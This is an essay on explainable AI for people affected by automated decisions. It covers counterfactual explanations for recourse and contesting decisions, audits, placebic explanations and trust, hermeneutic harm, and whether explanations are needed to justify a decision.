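Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs. Employers' systems rejected him because of his results on a personality test, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. To contest the rejections, he needed the counterfactual explanation that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. He also had to show that his illness caused the low score and that it was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that he had performed well. The same explanation could be useless to another applicant who had the same score but no such reports.

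In a simpler imagined case, an employer turns down Kenji, who would have got the job if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. The usual method looks for the smallest change, so it gives the year of experience as the explanation. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even though that change is not minimal. They hold that a counterfactual matters for contesting a decision if it varies a feature that the decision-maker should not have used, and if the decision depends on that feature robustly enough to justify a review.

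Explanations for recourse and explanations for contestation need different content. Advice about the next application has to be about things the applicant can change, such as income or savings, so a good recourse method filters out race, sex and age. But someone who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the decision would have changed if those traits had been different.

Huang and Grote go further and say that a single counterfactual can't be expected to serve as both advice and evidence. That is usually true, but there are exceptions when a changeable feature stands in for a protected one, as years at an address might for a recent immigrant. The counterfactual about five years at her address could serve her in both ways. A counterfactual about being born in the country would show no change, because the formula doesn't include place of birth.

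Buchholz concluded nearly the opposite, that counterfactuals are suited to contesting decisions but fail at recourse. The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Buchholz asked what a person could do with the right counterfactual, whereas Huang and Grote ask how likely she is to receive it. A lender's interests conflict with hers, so a lender that can choose among many true counterfactuals has a reason to send one that is harmless to itself.

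### Why checking every combination gets expensive

Sending all the relevant counterfactuals would remove the need to choose among them, but there may be too many. A model can treat someone differently because of two traits together, even if neither alone would have changed the result.

The loan formula can illustrate this. Suppose a lender secretly added 2 points for white applicants and 2 points for men. An applicant who is a Black woman and scores 5 would get these answers:

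| Change tested | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Refused |
| If she were white | 7 | Refused |
| If she were a man | 7 | Refused |
| If she were a white man | 9 | Approved |

Someone who tested only one trait at a time would conclude that neither race nor sex made a difference. With *n* traits that each have two values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, which is 7 for three traits and 1,023 for ten. The number is larger when traits have more than two values. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and six age bands give 2 × 5 × 6 = 60 profiles, which leaves 59 alternatives to the applicant's own.

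A computer could work through 1,023 counterfactuals quickly, but it is harder for someone to read the results and decide which are evidence of wrongdoing. The growth in the number of counterfactuals also matters less to anyone who can look inside the model. In this example, an attribution that compared the applicant with a white man would immediately show −2 for race and −2 for sex, because the formula is a simple sum. Attribution is less reliable in a model whose inputs interact, such as one that penalises only women over 50.

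### A pattern that doesn't fit, and a record that is wrong

Some people have grounds to object to a prediction even though the model used only legitimate features. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun. The explanation is that the model would not have classified him as high-risk if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with this condition tend to have too much iron.

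If the model is 95% accurate, he has to argue that his case is among the 5% it gets wrong. The counterfactual helps him by showing which pattern the model relied on in his case. But to use it, he has to know about iron in vegan diets, anaemia, fatigue and his own condition. And if anyone knew in advance which counterfactual would reveal a weakness in the model, the developers would probably have fixed it already.

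In the third case, a bank denies Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio on file is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or out-of-date figures. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain level would have been enough, she can calculate that her actual ratio is already below it and spot the error. But errors like this are more or less random, so nothing ensures that the counterfactual she receives is about the faulty entry. The loan applicant has the same problem, because any one of three changes would have got her approved and only the one about the missed payment would alert her to the mistake.

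Huang and Grote recommend the simpler remedy of showing people the record and asking them to confirm it. If something is wrong, the bank can correct it and run the application again. This would catch every error the applicant can recognise, and the bank wouldn't need an explanation method. It wouldn't catch a mistake in the formula that calculates the ratio, unless the record also showed the result.

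### A limited number of questions

Huang and Grote want to let people query the model themselves because nobody else can predict which counterfactual a person needs. Behm could have tested his suspicion about the personality test and then a suspicion about race, instead of learning only that a PhD would have got him the job. People could also use private knowledge that they may not want to share with the decision-maker.

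The number of questions has to be limited because the answers leak information about the model and possibly about the people in its training data. If the lender returned scores, an applicant who knew her own score could work out all three weights in the loan formula by changing each of the three inputs once. Answers of only "approved" or "refused" would reveal less, but with enough of them she could still work out the formula.

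If the number of questions is limited, she has to choose which ones to ask. She could start with the most plausible suspicion, or spread her questions over different kinds of feature, such as her finances and her demographic traits. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows about her own life but not which parts of it matter, and needs a good doctor who knows what to ask. They therefore want case workers with legal, statistical and domain knowledge to help people choose their questions. They also suggest that model cards, the short documents that describe a model's performance, should list the features the model relies on most.

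All of this costs money. It may also expose business secrets, help well-off people to game the system, and hold algorithms to a standard that nobody applies to human officials. Huang and Grote do not say how much of this is acceptable. Their proposal is a sketch, and nobody yet knows how many questions a typical applicant would need, or how often she would find an error. Researchers could test this fairly easily by planting known errors in test records and counting how many people find with one question, five questions, or a case worker.

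### Do people notice unfair decisions?

Existing experiments mostly test whether people recognise bias when an explanation shows it to them. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal et al., 2024) compared models biased directly, through a protected trait, with models biased through a proxy. Explanations helped participants detect the direct bias but not the proxy bias, and in both cases tended to make them agree more with the biased model. Telling participants how the proxy was related to the protected trait helped them recognise the unfairness and make fairer decisions.

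In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had participants judge people's occupations from short biographies, with recommendations from an AI system. Explanations that highlighted words associated with gender made the system seem less fair, and participants overrode it more often. When the explanations highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, participants tended to accept the system's recommendations, including mistakes that followed gender stereotypes. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

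So people in these experiments reacted to whether an explanation *looked* discriminatory. This reaction is a weak safeguard against a lender that uses years at an address, which looks like an ordinary financial consideration. The results fit those of Adebayo and colleagues, whose participants rejected a faulty image classifier only when they had both a warning and a suitable explanation.

The experiments provide less evidence about contesting decisions. Participants judged strangers and had no private knowledge to compare with the explanation, while Aisha knows what she earns and owes. Explanations might therefore work better for finding errors in one's own record than for finding discrimination, but these experiments didn't test that.

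### Explanations and audits

Many critics would rather protect people by checking how a system affects everyone. Edwards and Veale, whom Gyevnar and colleagues discuss, warn of an "illusion of a legal right". They worry that organisations will get away with poor automated decisions as long as they give some explanation, even if nobody can use it. They prefer measures such as impact assessments, which require an organisation to examine the risks to people's data and rights. The philosopher Taylor similarly recommends evaluating the outcomes of automated decisions, because the explanations that would satisfy the moral case for a right to explanation are difficult or impossible to extract from these systems. Nannini points out that audits also have the advantage of moving the burden from individuals to experts with the power to investigate.

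The critics are largely right about discrimination by proxy. Suppose the lender approves 40% of applicants who arrived in the country within the last five years and 65% of everyone else. Every refusal letter could be accurate and specific, but no applicant could see the gap from her own letter. An auditor would find it by comparing the two rates, and could then investigate whether time at an address was responsible and whether it really predicted repayment. She would need to know which applicants were recent arrivals, and privacy law can make such data hard to use. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act eases this by extending the legal basis for certain data processing to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

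Audits are much worse at finding individual mistakes. Monitoring could show that a model is wrong about 500 of 10,000 patients without showing that Yaojun is one of them. A lender could also pass every test of equal treatment between groups while refusing one applicant because of a stranger's missed payment. Huang and Grote similarly argue that a model that performs similarly across groups may still have treated a particular person worse because of her race. They add that if protection relied only on experts, the person affected would have no means of acting herself.

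Neither approach protects people much unless an institution has to respond to them. Mike (2026) concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary for people to contest decisions under Article 22, but insufficient without genuine human oversight, rights to challenge and impact assessments. A lender's complaints department protects an applicant if it reads her bank statement and corrects her record, but does not help her if it only resends the explanation.

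## Explanations for trust and peace of mind

Suppose the complaints department checks the applicant's bank statement and finds that she did miss the payment. She has nothing to correct and doesn't plan to reapply, but the refusal still bothers her. An explanation might help her accept it, or leave her willing to deal with the lender again.

One reason to treat these effects as a purpose of explanation, and not just a side effect, comes from research on how people explain things to each other, which Miller reviews. The psychologist Lombrozo lists learning, persuasion and assigning blame among the functions of explanation. Malle, who studies how people explain behaviour, thinks people ask for explanations either to find meaning, by resolving contradictions in what they know, or to manage their dealings with others, including by changing others' emotions. The refused applicant could want an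 explanation for any of these reasons. For example, she might want to know whether to blame herself or the lender's rules.

Persuasion is the most controversial of these functions, because the explainer may want trust while the recipient wants to understand. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better if it leads someone to act in a positive way. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) accepts persuasion as a goal only when it results from understanding how the system works, the mistakes it can make and its safety measures. This condition seems safer than Miller's, since a lender can easily convince itself that accepting a loan refusal is good for the applicant.

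### Four effects that can come apart

Researchers often study several psychological effects together, but an explanation can produce one without the others:

- *Satisfaction* is being content with the explanation, for example because it seems clear and detailed enough.
- The *feeling of understanding* is a person's belief that they know how the system works, whether or not they do.
- *Reported trust* is how far people say they trust the system, usually on a questionnaire.
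- *Making sense of an event* means fitting it into what one already believes about oneself and the world.

An applicant could be satisfied with a clear letter but trust the lender less because of what she learned from it, or she could understand the formula perfectly and still be unable to accept that the lender judged her by it. Researchers can ask about the first three effects right after showing someone an explanation. Making sense of an event can take much longer, and none of the experiments described below measured it.

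### Hermeneutic harm

The best reason to take peace of mind seriously is that losing it can be a harm in itself. *Hidden Risks* (Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) defines *hermeneutic harm* as emotional and psychological pain caused by a prolonged inability to make sense of events in one's life. This secondary harm arises when someone tries to deal with an earlier event, as when a person is traumatised after a mugging. The earlier event doesn't have to be an injustice. For example, a lender's model could work as intended and still leave an applicant struggling to understand what happened to her.

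Rebera and colleagues draw on psychological research into how people make sense of events by comparing what happened with what they expected. If the two conflict, people can revise either their account of the event or their expectations. An applicant who thought she was a reliable borrower might decide that this lender is unusually strict, or that her finances are weaker than she believed. If the lender gives no reason, she has little basis for choosing between these explanations.

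When someone else caused the harm, people also want to know who did it and why. Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in apartheid South Africa, told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission: "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive." Someone refused a loan has suffered far less, but may also need to know who or what was responsible.

XAI could help in some cases, such as one that Rebera and colleagues imagine. A bank refuses a small business owner a loan and sends her a huge data file that she isn't sure how to open. At a meeting, the bank's IT staff list many of the features the model used but can't say how particular parts of her application affected the result. An explanation in ordinary language of why the bank refused her instead of approving her would give her information she could use.

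Rebera and colleagues see limits to this remedy. Explanations of opaque models are approximations, and a bad explanation can make things worse by showing people how little sense they can make of a decision. The way someone gives an explanation also matters. In another version of the story, the bank manager invites the business owner in, explains the refusal in detail, answers her objections and suggests other ways to borrow. The owner may be able to make sense of the refusal even if she still disagrees with the bank's criteria, partly because the manager has treated her with respect. Rebera and colleagues doubt that an AI system could fully replace the manager. A language model might manage the conversation, but they think its concern would probably be insincere.

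The most serious limit is that some people understand a decision but still object to how the system made it. Rebera and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that calculates that stopping for a pedestrian would cause a pile-up, and hits him instead. The pedestrian may know exactly why the car did this and still be unable to accept that it traded his safety against other people's. A more detailed explanation would not help him, because the trade-off itself troubles him. Rebera and colleagues therefore also suggest other responses, such as organisations that offer victims therapeutic, legal or financial support.

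Their argument rests mostly on imagined cases, so it shows that AI systems can cause hermeneutic harm but not how often they do. Researchers could also test the doubt about replacing the bank manager by having a person explain some refusals and a language model explain others, then asking the applicants months later whether the decision still troubled them.

### Trust and warranted trust

Companies benefit from being trusted, which is a reason to be suspicious of explanations meant to increase trust. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, separates trust, an attitude people can have towards someone who doesn't deserve it, from trustworthiness, a property of whoever they trust. *Warranted trust* is justified by the trustworthiness of its object, while mere trust is the attitude alone, however it came about. Cheon accepts that increasing trust can be good for business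 but denies that this creates a moral duty to explain. The duty exists because the people who receive decisions need their trust to be warranted. Accuracy may outweigh this duty, for instance in medical diagnosis.

Following the philosopher Karen Jones, Cheon holds that trustworthiness requires competence and responsiveness. A competent lender can do what applicants count on it to do, and a responsive one treats the fact that they are counting on it as a compelling reason to do it. A formula can be competent but not responsive, so Cheon argues that people's trust is in the whole arrangement, including the developers, the staff who use the model, and the institutions that test and regulate it. Explanations help to warrant this trust by letting people examine whether the arrangement uses the model fairly.

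One objection is that reliability should be enough, since people justifiably rely on pills that nobody can fully explain if trials have shown they are safe and effective. Cheon agrees that this reliance is justified but replies that people also expect decisions that affect them to be fair, which a good record of predictions doesn't establish. The lender's formula might predict defaults very accurately and still disadvantage recent immigrants because it uses years at an address.

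The philosopher Robbins raises a harder objection, which is that an applicant may not know whether her debt-to-income ratio is a good reason to refuse her. Cheon answers that explanations are necessary for recipients but not always sufficient, and that people also need background knowledge. This is fair, but it means the letter alone gives many applicants little more justification for their trust than they had before. Their trust would be better founded if they also knew that a competent regulator had examined the lender's reasons.

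In a review of another paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a stricter definition, on which trusting someone means relying on them without monitoring them. This makes the benefit of warranted trust clearer. An applicant with good grounds for trusting a lender can stop checking its decisions, which saves her effort and worry. If she stops checking without good grounds, she may miss a mistake.

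### Explanations that carry no information

In the psychologist Ellen Langer's experiment, mentioned earlier, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier whether she could go ahead of them. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether AI systems can have the same effect. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother with a diet app. One group got no explanations. Another got real explanations, for example that the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs. A third got *placebic* explanations, which have the form of a reason but no useful content, for example that the app needed the details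 "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The table shows how many of the ten people in each group agreed with two statements, and how many chose a salad that the app recommended although the mother disliked salad.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
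| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The placebic explanations did nearly as well as the real ones on trust, and more people felt that they understood. But the groups were tiny, everyone had a background in IT, and Eiband and colleagues ran no statistical tests. The placebic text also had some content, since it promised users the best result if they followed the recommendation.

Later results are mixed. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert gave 37 teenagers mathematics exercises with real, placebic or no explanations of why the system had picked each exercise. They found no significant difference between placebic explanations and none. Real explanations raised a combined trust score, which covered qualities such as competence and honesty, but did not raise answers to a single direct question about trust. Each group had only 12 or 13 teenagers, so the study could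 easily have missed a moderate effect.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 189 people practised choosing the best age at which to claim US Social Security, the state pension. Participants found the placebic and informative explanations equally satisfying, but in a later test without help, those who had received informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had received placebic ones.

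People don't accept just anything as an explanation. Ooge and colleagues cite an experiment in which meaningless explanations made an image recognition system seem less accurate. Shymanski and colleagues cite another in which placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. They add that Langer found people less willing to accept an empty reason when the favour was bigger. Applicants refused a loan may therefore be harder to satisfy than users of a diet app, because they have more at stake, though these experiments didn't test anything with such high stakes.

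### Feeling that one understands

People also overestimate their own understanding when no AI is involved. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts, their participants thought they knew how things like zips and bicycles worked, but their confidence dropped sharply when they had to explain them in detail. Similarly, Chromik and colleagues found that people who had seen explanations of a model felt that they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. Participants rated their own understanding lower after they took a test.

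An explanation may feel clear partly because of what it leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports an experiment in which people understood the stated content of the explanations they found easiest well, but often got the unstated implications wrong. The attributions for the loan make this kind of mistake easy, since the applicant could wrongly take the −2 for income to mean that an average income would have got her the loan.

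Language models can now easily produce this feeling of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from XAI methods such as SHAP and LIME, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The written explanations raised the feeling of understanding by 0.35 points and reported trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the least experience of XAI gained the most. A statistical analysis suggested that part of the extra trust came from participants feeling that they understood more.

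The gains appeared in all seven scenarios, so they are fairly convincing evidence about attitudes. But Truss and colleagues didn't test what people had understood, and they compared the text with no text, not with placebic text. Some of the effect might therefore have come from having any fluent paragraph next to the chart. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) includes a placebic comparison. Average confidence was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with text written for the case in question, and 3.90 with text written for a different case.

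### How much explanations raise trust

Atf and Lewis (2025) had many more tests of the link between explanation and trust to draw on than Langer and colleagues did in 2021. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, they screened 1,305 publications from 2017 to 2024 and combined the results of 90 studies. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust.

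Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results. "Weak" is the better description because it fits the thresholds they cite. The average also combines studies whose results differ widely. They estimate that about 78% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance.

Individual experiments have found that explanations can lower trust, raise it or leave it unchanged. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations lowered trust in a trustworthy system compared with none, possibly because they were too long or complex. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations reduced trust in a very accurate classifier and made no difference to trust in a very bad one, which people distrusted anyway. But in *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), an experiment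 with 162 people, potentially misleading explanations raised trust in an unreliable system on a task where users could hardly judge its answers for themselves. Loan applicants are usually in that position too, because they don't see how the lender's other predictions turn out.

### Does empty comfort count?

These results suggest a serious objection to the psychological function. If an empty explanation can satisfy people and increase their trust, a company that aims at those effects has no reason to tell them anything. Eiband and colleagues quote the researcher Adrian Weller's worry that companies might use an empty explanation as "a psychological tool to soothe users". The objection holds even if users' decisions stay the same, because they would feel informed when they were not.

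One can reply, using Cheon's distinction, that raising trust is a legitimate purpose only when the trust is deserved. An empty explanation can increase trust without giving anyone a reason to think that the lender is competent or responsive. One test is whether the applicant would still feel reassured if she knew everything the lender knows about her case. If she wouldn't, the lender should not try to reassure her.

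The reply works less well when someone is trying to make sense of an event. Rebera and colleagues say that the truth of an account then matters less than whether it is coherent and fits the person's other beliefs. Even "bad luck" can be enough. They add that wildly untrue accounts are less likely to fit. However, an applicant who can't see the lender's records might find a false account of her refusal coherent. Rebera and colleagues also warn that too much emphasis on psychologically fitting explanations could help people who want to deceive.

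False comfort can also stop her from looking further. Suppose again that the missed payment belonged to somebody else. A kind letter about the many factors in a lending decision might lead her to accept the refusal without ever asking to see the record that would have got her the loan. The lender could instead tell her that it refused her because of a missed payment, and acknowledge that the news is disappointing. The sympathy might comfort her just as much, and she would still have a reason to check.

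## Explanations for justification, and the view that they are not needed for it

A loan applicant can find that her record is accurate, get over her disappointment, and still think that how long she had lived at her address shouldn't have counted against her. To answer that objection, an explanation has to serve the normative function by justifying the use of that factor, and describing the formula again doesn't justify it.

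### Why it happened and whether it was right

Lawyers often treat explaining and justifying as parts of one practice. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) says that an explanation identifies the main factors behind a decision, and that a justification also gives the reasons the decision was right and just. On this view every justification includes an explanation, so a lender that doesn't know what led to a refusal can't justify it. Much of the dispute about the normative function is over whether a justification must include an explanation.

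Philosophers draw a related distinction between a *motivating reason*, which is what moved someone to act, and a *normative reason*, which counts in favour of the action. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

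In the loan case, evidence that people who moved recently default more often would be a normative reason for the refusal, and evidence that the rule mainly excludes recent immigrants would be one against it.

A decision procedure can also be completely clear and still be unjustified. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple algorithm for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Patients who learned this would trust the algorithm less, even though they understood it better.

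### Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, DC set out to improve its schools and introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

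Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people in this position have a moral right to an explanation. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose no burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

The interest here is *informed self-advocacy*, which consists of three abilities:

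| Ability | What the explanation should contain | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Representation: having a say in the rules | The rule and the main reasons for it | Recent immigrants comment on a plan to score time at an address |
| Agency: using the rules to reach one's goals | The rule and general facts about what causes the outcomes it rewards | An applicant learns what helps borrowers to repay |
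| Accountability: getting mistakes and unfairness corrected | The rule and the main reasons why it was right to apply it | An applicant argues that moving for a better job shouldn't count against her |

These abilities matter most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and that give some people authority over others. Vredenburgh includes private institutions that distribute important goods. The people who set the rules may have bad reasons for them, and even those with good intentions know little about the lives of the people affected. These problems also arise without computers. Vredenburgh's first example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is accused of.

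The explanations she has in mind differ from those XAI usually produces. To support applicants' agency, she wants facts about what generally leads people to repay, not a counterfactual about one person's inputs. Applicants who knew these facts could become more reliable borrowers instead of trying to improve a proxy for reliability, such as time at one address. They would also need to know the lender's formula, because if regular saving helps people repay but the formula ignores savings, saving won't get them a loan.

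One objection is that people only need evidence that something is wrong, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Kyle Behm, the jobseeker whom employers rejected after personality tests, never got an explanation, but a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. That was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and most people with the same evidence wouldn't have known what to do with it. Similarly, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score may not know that the employer used the score to measure trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether the score does measure it. She needs to know the employer's reason to challenge it.

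The cost of explanations is a harder problem. A simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, while a detailed one may be useful only to experts. Tailoring an explanation to each person would avoid both problems, but it would be expensive and require decision-makers to collect a lot of personal data. Vredenburgh responds that institutions owe people a high-level description of the rules and free expert help in using it.

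A general description of how a system works can be enough to reveal a mistake. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The algorithm would record her as earning $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had no income and was entitled to benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing exactly how the system had processed their own cases.

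The experts help people who can't work this out alone. When Indiana automated decisions about welfare eligibility, claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single claimant could.

Vredenburgh accepts that some systems are too complex for any simple description to be accurate. She thinks the right to explanation forbids using such a system if it distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, and they have no chance to understand how to comply with its rules. She allows more abstract explanations if the system distributes benefits, such as jobs, and applicants are equally well placed to understand the criteria.

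### What the powerful owe, and what decision subjects ask

The philosopher Seth Lazar bases the duty to explain on power. As Taylor (2023) reports in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Lazar argues that automated decision-making intensifies existing power relations, so the people who authorise this power must be able to determine whether it is used legitimately and with proper authority. A system that nobody could check would not meet this requirement, even if it produced the best possible results. The argument gives citizens a claim to an explanation even if they never apply for anything. It seems stronger for a welfare office, which acts in the public's name, than for a private lender.

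Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people see an automated system as expressing the intentions and values of the institution that uses it, so they ask why a result is right as well as how the system produced it. Explaining why a result is right takes a justification, by which they mean an account of the norms and values behind the system's use, not text that a model generates to rationalise one output.

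They claim that such justifications give decision subjects information that XAI usually omits, help those subjects decide whether to accept or contest a decision, and encourage everyone involved in building and running a system to consider whether they could defend their choices.

One example is a system for rating jobseekers' chances of finding work, which the Austrian employment agency planned to use until a court stopped it in 2020. One sample justification gives arguments on both sides of whether misclassification could harm jobseekers. Another lists the ethical principles that the agency says are behind the system.

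The first sample is more useful to a jobseeker because it gives her something she can dispute. A list of principles might only show her how the agency wants to be seen, and Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system meets those principles in practice. Their position paper doesn't test the samples on jobseekers. They also insist that institutions, not individuals, should be mainly responsible for checking that decisions are legitimate.

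### What giving reasons does in law

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues ask what the law gains from requiring so many people to give reasons. In their first paper and a longer article, *Lost in Translation* (2023), they identify four functions:

- *Better decisions.* People who may have to give reasons think more slowly and carefully, and try to reach decisions they can defend. This can happen even if nobody ever asks for the reasons.
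- *Due process.* Reasons help a person to write a rebuttal and estimate the chances of an appeal. They also leave a record for whoever reviews the decision.
- *Respect for autonomy.* Giving reasons treats the recipient as someone who can assess and criticise a decision. This matters even for a supreme court ruling that nobody can appeal against.
- *Stronger authority.* Reasons make people more willing to accept decisions, because they make the institution more accountable and legitimate and show others what to expect from it.

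Most of these functions work by influencing the person who decides. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues support this with the example of jurors, who don't have to give reasons. The law restrains their judgment in other ways, such as making them deliberate together.

From this they argue that XAI can serve only the last function. A model doesn't worry about its reputation or about losing an appeal, so the prospect of having to explain a decision can't make it decide more carefully. It is doubtful that a machine-generated explanation shows anyone respect. XAI has limited value for due process because it doesn't produce what the law regards as an explanation. But it can make people trust a system and accept its decisions. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider this dangerous, since the system would gain authority without the safeguards that normally help an institution deserve it. The diet app that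 gained users' trust with empty explanations shows why they might worry.

### When a person still decides

This argument assumes that a machine has replaced the human decision-maker. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues consider a case where it hasn't. Herbert, a human resources manager, makes the final decision on job applicants with advice from an accredited hiring system. Because the system is biased against Black women, it recommends rejecting April. Herbert has good grounds for thinking the system is fair, and he follows its advice.

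Baum and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination, and perhaps nobody is. If he learned from an explanation that the system had relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and look more closely.

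An explanation would also help Herbert when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he ranks April among the top three applicants and the system doesn't. The system might be biased, or it might have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If he can't tell which, he has no good basis for choosing between its judgment and his own.

With a human in charge, XAI can therefore serve more of the legal functions. Herbert can make a better decision if he knows what the advice is based on, and he has an incentive to be careful because others can blame him for the result. April can put her objections to him, and he can give her his own reasons, which shows respect more convincingly than an automated message does. Joshua Brand, of Télécom Paris, similarly argues that XAI helps people to justify what they do and so to keep meaningful control.

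All of this depends on Herbert thinking for himself. If he approves every recommendation and pastes the system's explanation into his letters, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' objections apply again. Even if he does think, he may miss a proxy that looks relevant to the job, as participants in earlier experiments did.

The argument is also too strong for fully automated decisions, because people still design the systems. US credit law's effect on lenders is an example of the first legal function, although the law influences how the formula is designed and can't make the lender consider any one application more carefully. The due process objection is also weaker now that the EU's highest court has indicated that it could be enough to state how different data would have changed the result.

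### Does an XAI output give a reason?

Baum and colleagues think XAI should provide *reason explanations*, which explain an action by the motivating reasons behind it. A hiring system has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, so they define its motivating reasons by their role. Information that helped produce a recommendation can count as one of the system's reasons, whether or not the system is aware of anything.

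Good reason explanations would also show *how* each piece of information counted. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the credit for her degree and as a further point against her. Herbert, who has low moral standards, agrees that the degree no longer counts but thinks such a well-connected family would be an asset to the company. He could learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, but not which of the two roles the bribe had played. He would need to know this to work out where he and the system disagree.

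Baum and colleagues admit that the processes inside a neural network may be inaccessible or incomprehensible to people, and may not involve reasoning. They suggest building a simpler system that behaves similarly on similar cases, as LIME does, and attributing reasons to the simpler system. They add that explanations of human actions also simplify.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects this approach. On one family of philosophical views, motivating reasons are causes or dispositions that involve a normative attitude, such as regarding something as counting in favour of an action. Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's internal states could amount to such an attitude. On the other main family of views, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. This requires a decision-maker with recognisable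 concerns and beliefs, which black-box models lack. Graff prefers to treat XAI outputs as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, and warns that talk of reasons could create false expectations and lead people to rely too much on a system.

There is a similar dispute about science. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues, against the philosopher Koskinen, that XAI can provide reasons that publicly justify an opaque system's outputs. He points out that scientists who don't use AI also have to accept some uncertainty about their conclusions.

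The choice of word may not matter much to Herbert, who can compare the system's grounds with his own whether he calls them reasons or causes. It matters more to an applicant, who may assume that whoever gives a reason can also defend it. In Taylor's example, a lender refuses a mortgage because of a short loan history. Loan history might matter because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it goes with being wealthy, which is arguably a less fair basis. A feature attribution could be the same in both cases. The applicant would have to ask the lender why it uses loan history, and if an algorithm picked the variable, even the lender may not know.

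### Pursuing the goals without explanations

Several philosophers conclude that people should stop relying on explanations to justify decisions. One argument, from Maya Krishnan, is that the problems explanations are meant to solve have more direct solutions. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes her solutions to three of them. If decision-makers need justification for relying on a system, its reliability provides it. To address discrimination, auditors can compare outcomes between groups and correct the model without understanding how it works. And if people need to combine a system's output with their own judgment, it is enough to know which features the system considered.

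Requiring explanations can also do harm. Buijsman cites Alex London's argument that if doctors prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed. The objection is weaker when an explainable system is just as accurate, and Buijsman notes that studies haven't found a clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

Taylor begins with more sympathy for explanations. She accepts that they could help people judge fairness, protect their autonomy and detect wider social harm, but she sees three obstacles to a right to them:

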